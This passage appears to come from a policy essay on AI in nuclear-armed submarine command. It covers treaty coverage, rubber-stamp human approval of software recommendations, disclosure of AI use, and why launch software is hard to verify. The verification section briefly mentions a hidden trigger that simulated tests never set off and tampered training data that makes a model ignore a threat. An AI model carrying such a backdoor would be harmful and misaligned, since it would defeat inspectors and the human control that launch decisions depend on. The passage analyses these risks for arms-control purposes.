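| US-China statement, 2024 | Two governments, politically | Not covered | Not covered once a leader has ordered use | Kept for a fixed target; broken if silence triggers the attack |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nobody, legally | Probably not covered | Covered | Broken on a plain reading |

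These entries are interpretations, and a government's lawyers might dispute several of them. The promises most clearly cover a leader's decision to launch, which few governments wanted to automate.

### When approval is only a formality

Critics of "human in the loop" policies object that a person can be in the loop and still only approve what a machine proposes. If a submarine's software changed 80 aim points in the 15 minutes before a launch, an officer who had to approve every change would have about 11 seconds for each. Mennesson and Harjani add that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a colleague's, so people under pressure may rely on it too much.

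Nobody can tell from the number of approvals whether the officer is really checking. An officer who approves 98% of recommendations may be careless, or the software may be very good. What matters is whether the officer approves wrong recommendations much less often than correct ones. If a share e of recommendations is wrong, and the officer approves a share a of the wrong ones and b of the correct ones, the share of approved recommendations that are wrong is:

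ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

If software is wrong 1% of the time, and an officer approves 95% of its wrong recommendations and 98% of its correct ones, then 0.97% of the approved recommendations are wrong. The officer's review has barely reduced the error rate. If the officer has better information and approves only 20% of the wrong recommendations and 95% of the correct ones, the figure falls to 0.21%. However, the officer then rejects one correct recommendation in 20. Rejecting a correct sonar label hardly matters, but rejecting a genuine launch order would be a serious failure to meet the requirement that valid orders always be carried out.

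Defenders of human control can therefore answer that approval is worth something if the people giving it have training, time and independent information. A navy can provide the training and measure its effect by planting errors in drills. The crew of a hidden submarine often has more time to decide than a president facing incoming missiles, unless the launch is set for a fixed hour. Independent information is the weak point, because a crew that has lost contact may have only the data the software has already used.

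Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, because leaders may otherwise not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. The same disclosure would help with messages from shore. A short mark showing that AI was used would take up almost none of the broadcast. The crew still could not investigate the message's claim, but they would know to look harder for other evidence.

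### What inspectors could check

Governments can verify some limits on submarines. Missile tubes are big enough for satellites to see while a boat is in port. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit submarine bases and count the warheads on a missile without needing to know where any boat went afterwards.

Software is much harder to inspect. The difference between recommending a launch and ordering one might be a single setting, as in Lowther and McGiffin's design, which has a manual and an automatic mode. An inspector who read all the code would find both modes but still not know which one the navy would use in a war. No navy would allow such an inspection anyway, because it could reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

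If the inspectors could only test the software, and it never tried to launch by itself in 1,000 simulated crises, they could be 95% confident that it would try to in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 crises of the same kind. That limit is still too high to be reassuring when the risk is nuclear war, and the result would be meaningless if the owner had hidden a trigger that the tests never set off.

Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it when the submarine sailed and when it returned. A match would show that the two copies were identical, but not what the computer had run in between or whether the submarine had a hidden second computer. During the patrol, nobody could check anything without contacting the submarine.

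Even a navy may struggle to verify its own system. Mennesson and Harjani warn that someone could tamper with training data so that a model ignores a particular threat, and that the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis.

Physical limits would be easier to verify. A state could promise not to build uncrewed nuclear vehicles, which is roughly McGuire's bright line. Poseidon is large and needs a special submarine to carry it, so other countries might notice a violation. It would be harder to tell whether a smaller vehicle carried a nuclear or conventional warhead. For crewed submarines, a navy might show an ally that a launch requires a switch that can only be moved by hand, but it would be much less willing to show an enemy.

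Declarations can be useful even when nobody can verify them. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, although neither side could inspect the other's target data and crews could have quickly restored the old targets. A government that publicly rules out launch by software gives its engineers a requirement to design for and its officers grounds to object to proposed exceptions. It could also state what its submarines do by default when they lose contact, at least those without a crew. Britain might reasonably refuse to say more about its crewed boats, since its deterrent depends partly on keeping the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders secret.

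Navies could also share their test methods without sharing the results. They might agree on how often to plant a false sonar label in a drill, how long an officer should have before approving a new aim point, or how to test a model with its main data source switched off. Britain and the United States could start, because they already use the same missile. Russian or Chinese officers could use the same methods privately, without their governments having to admit that crews had failed a test.
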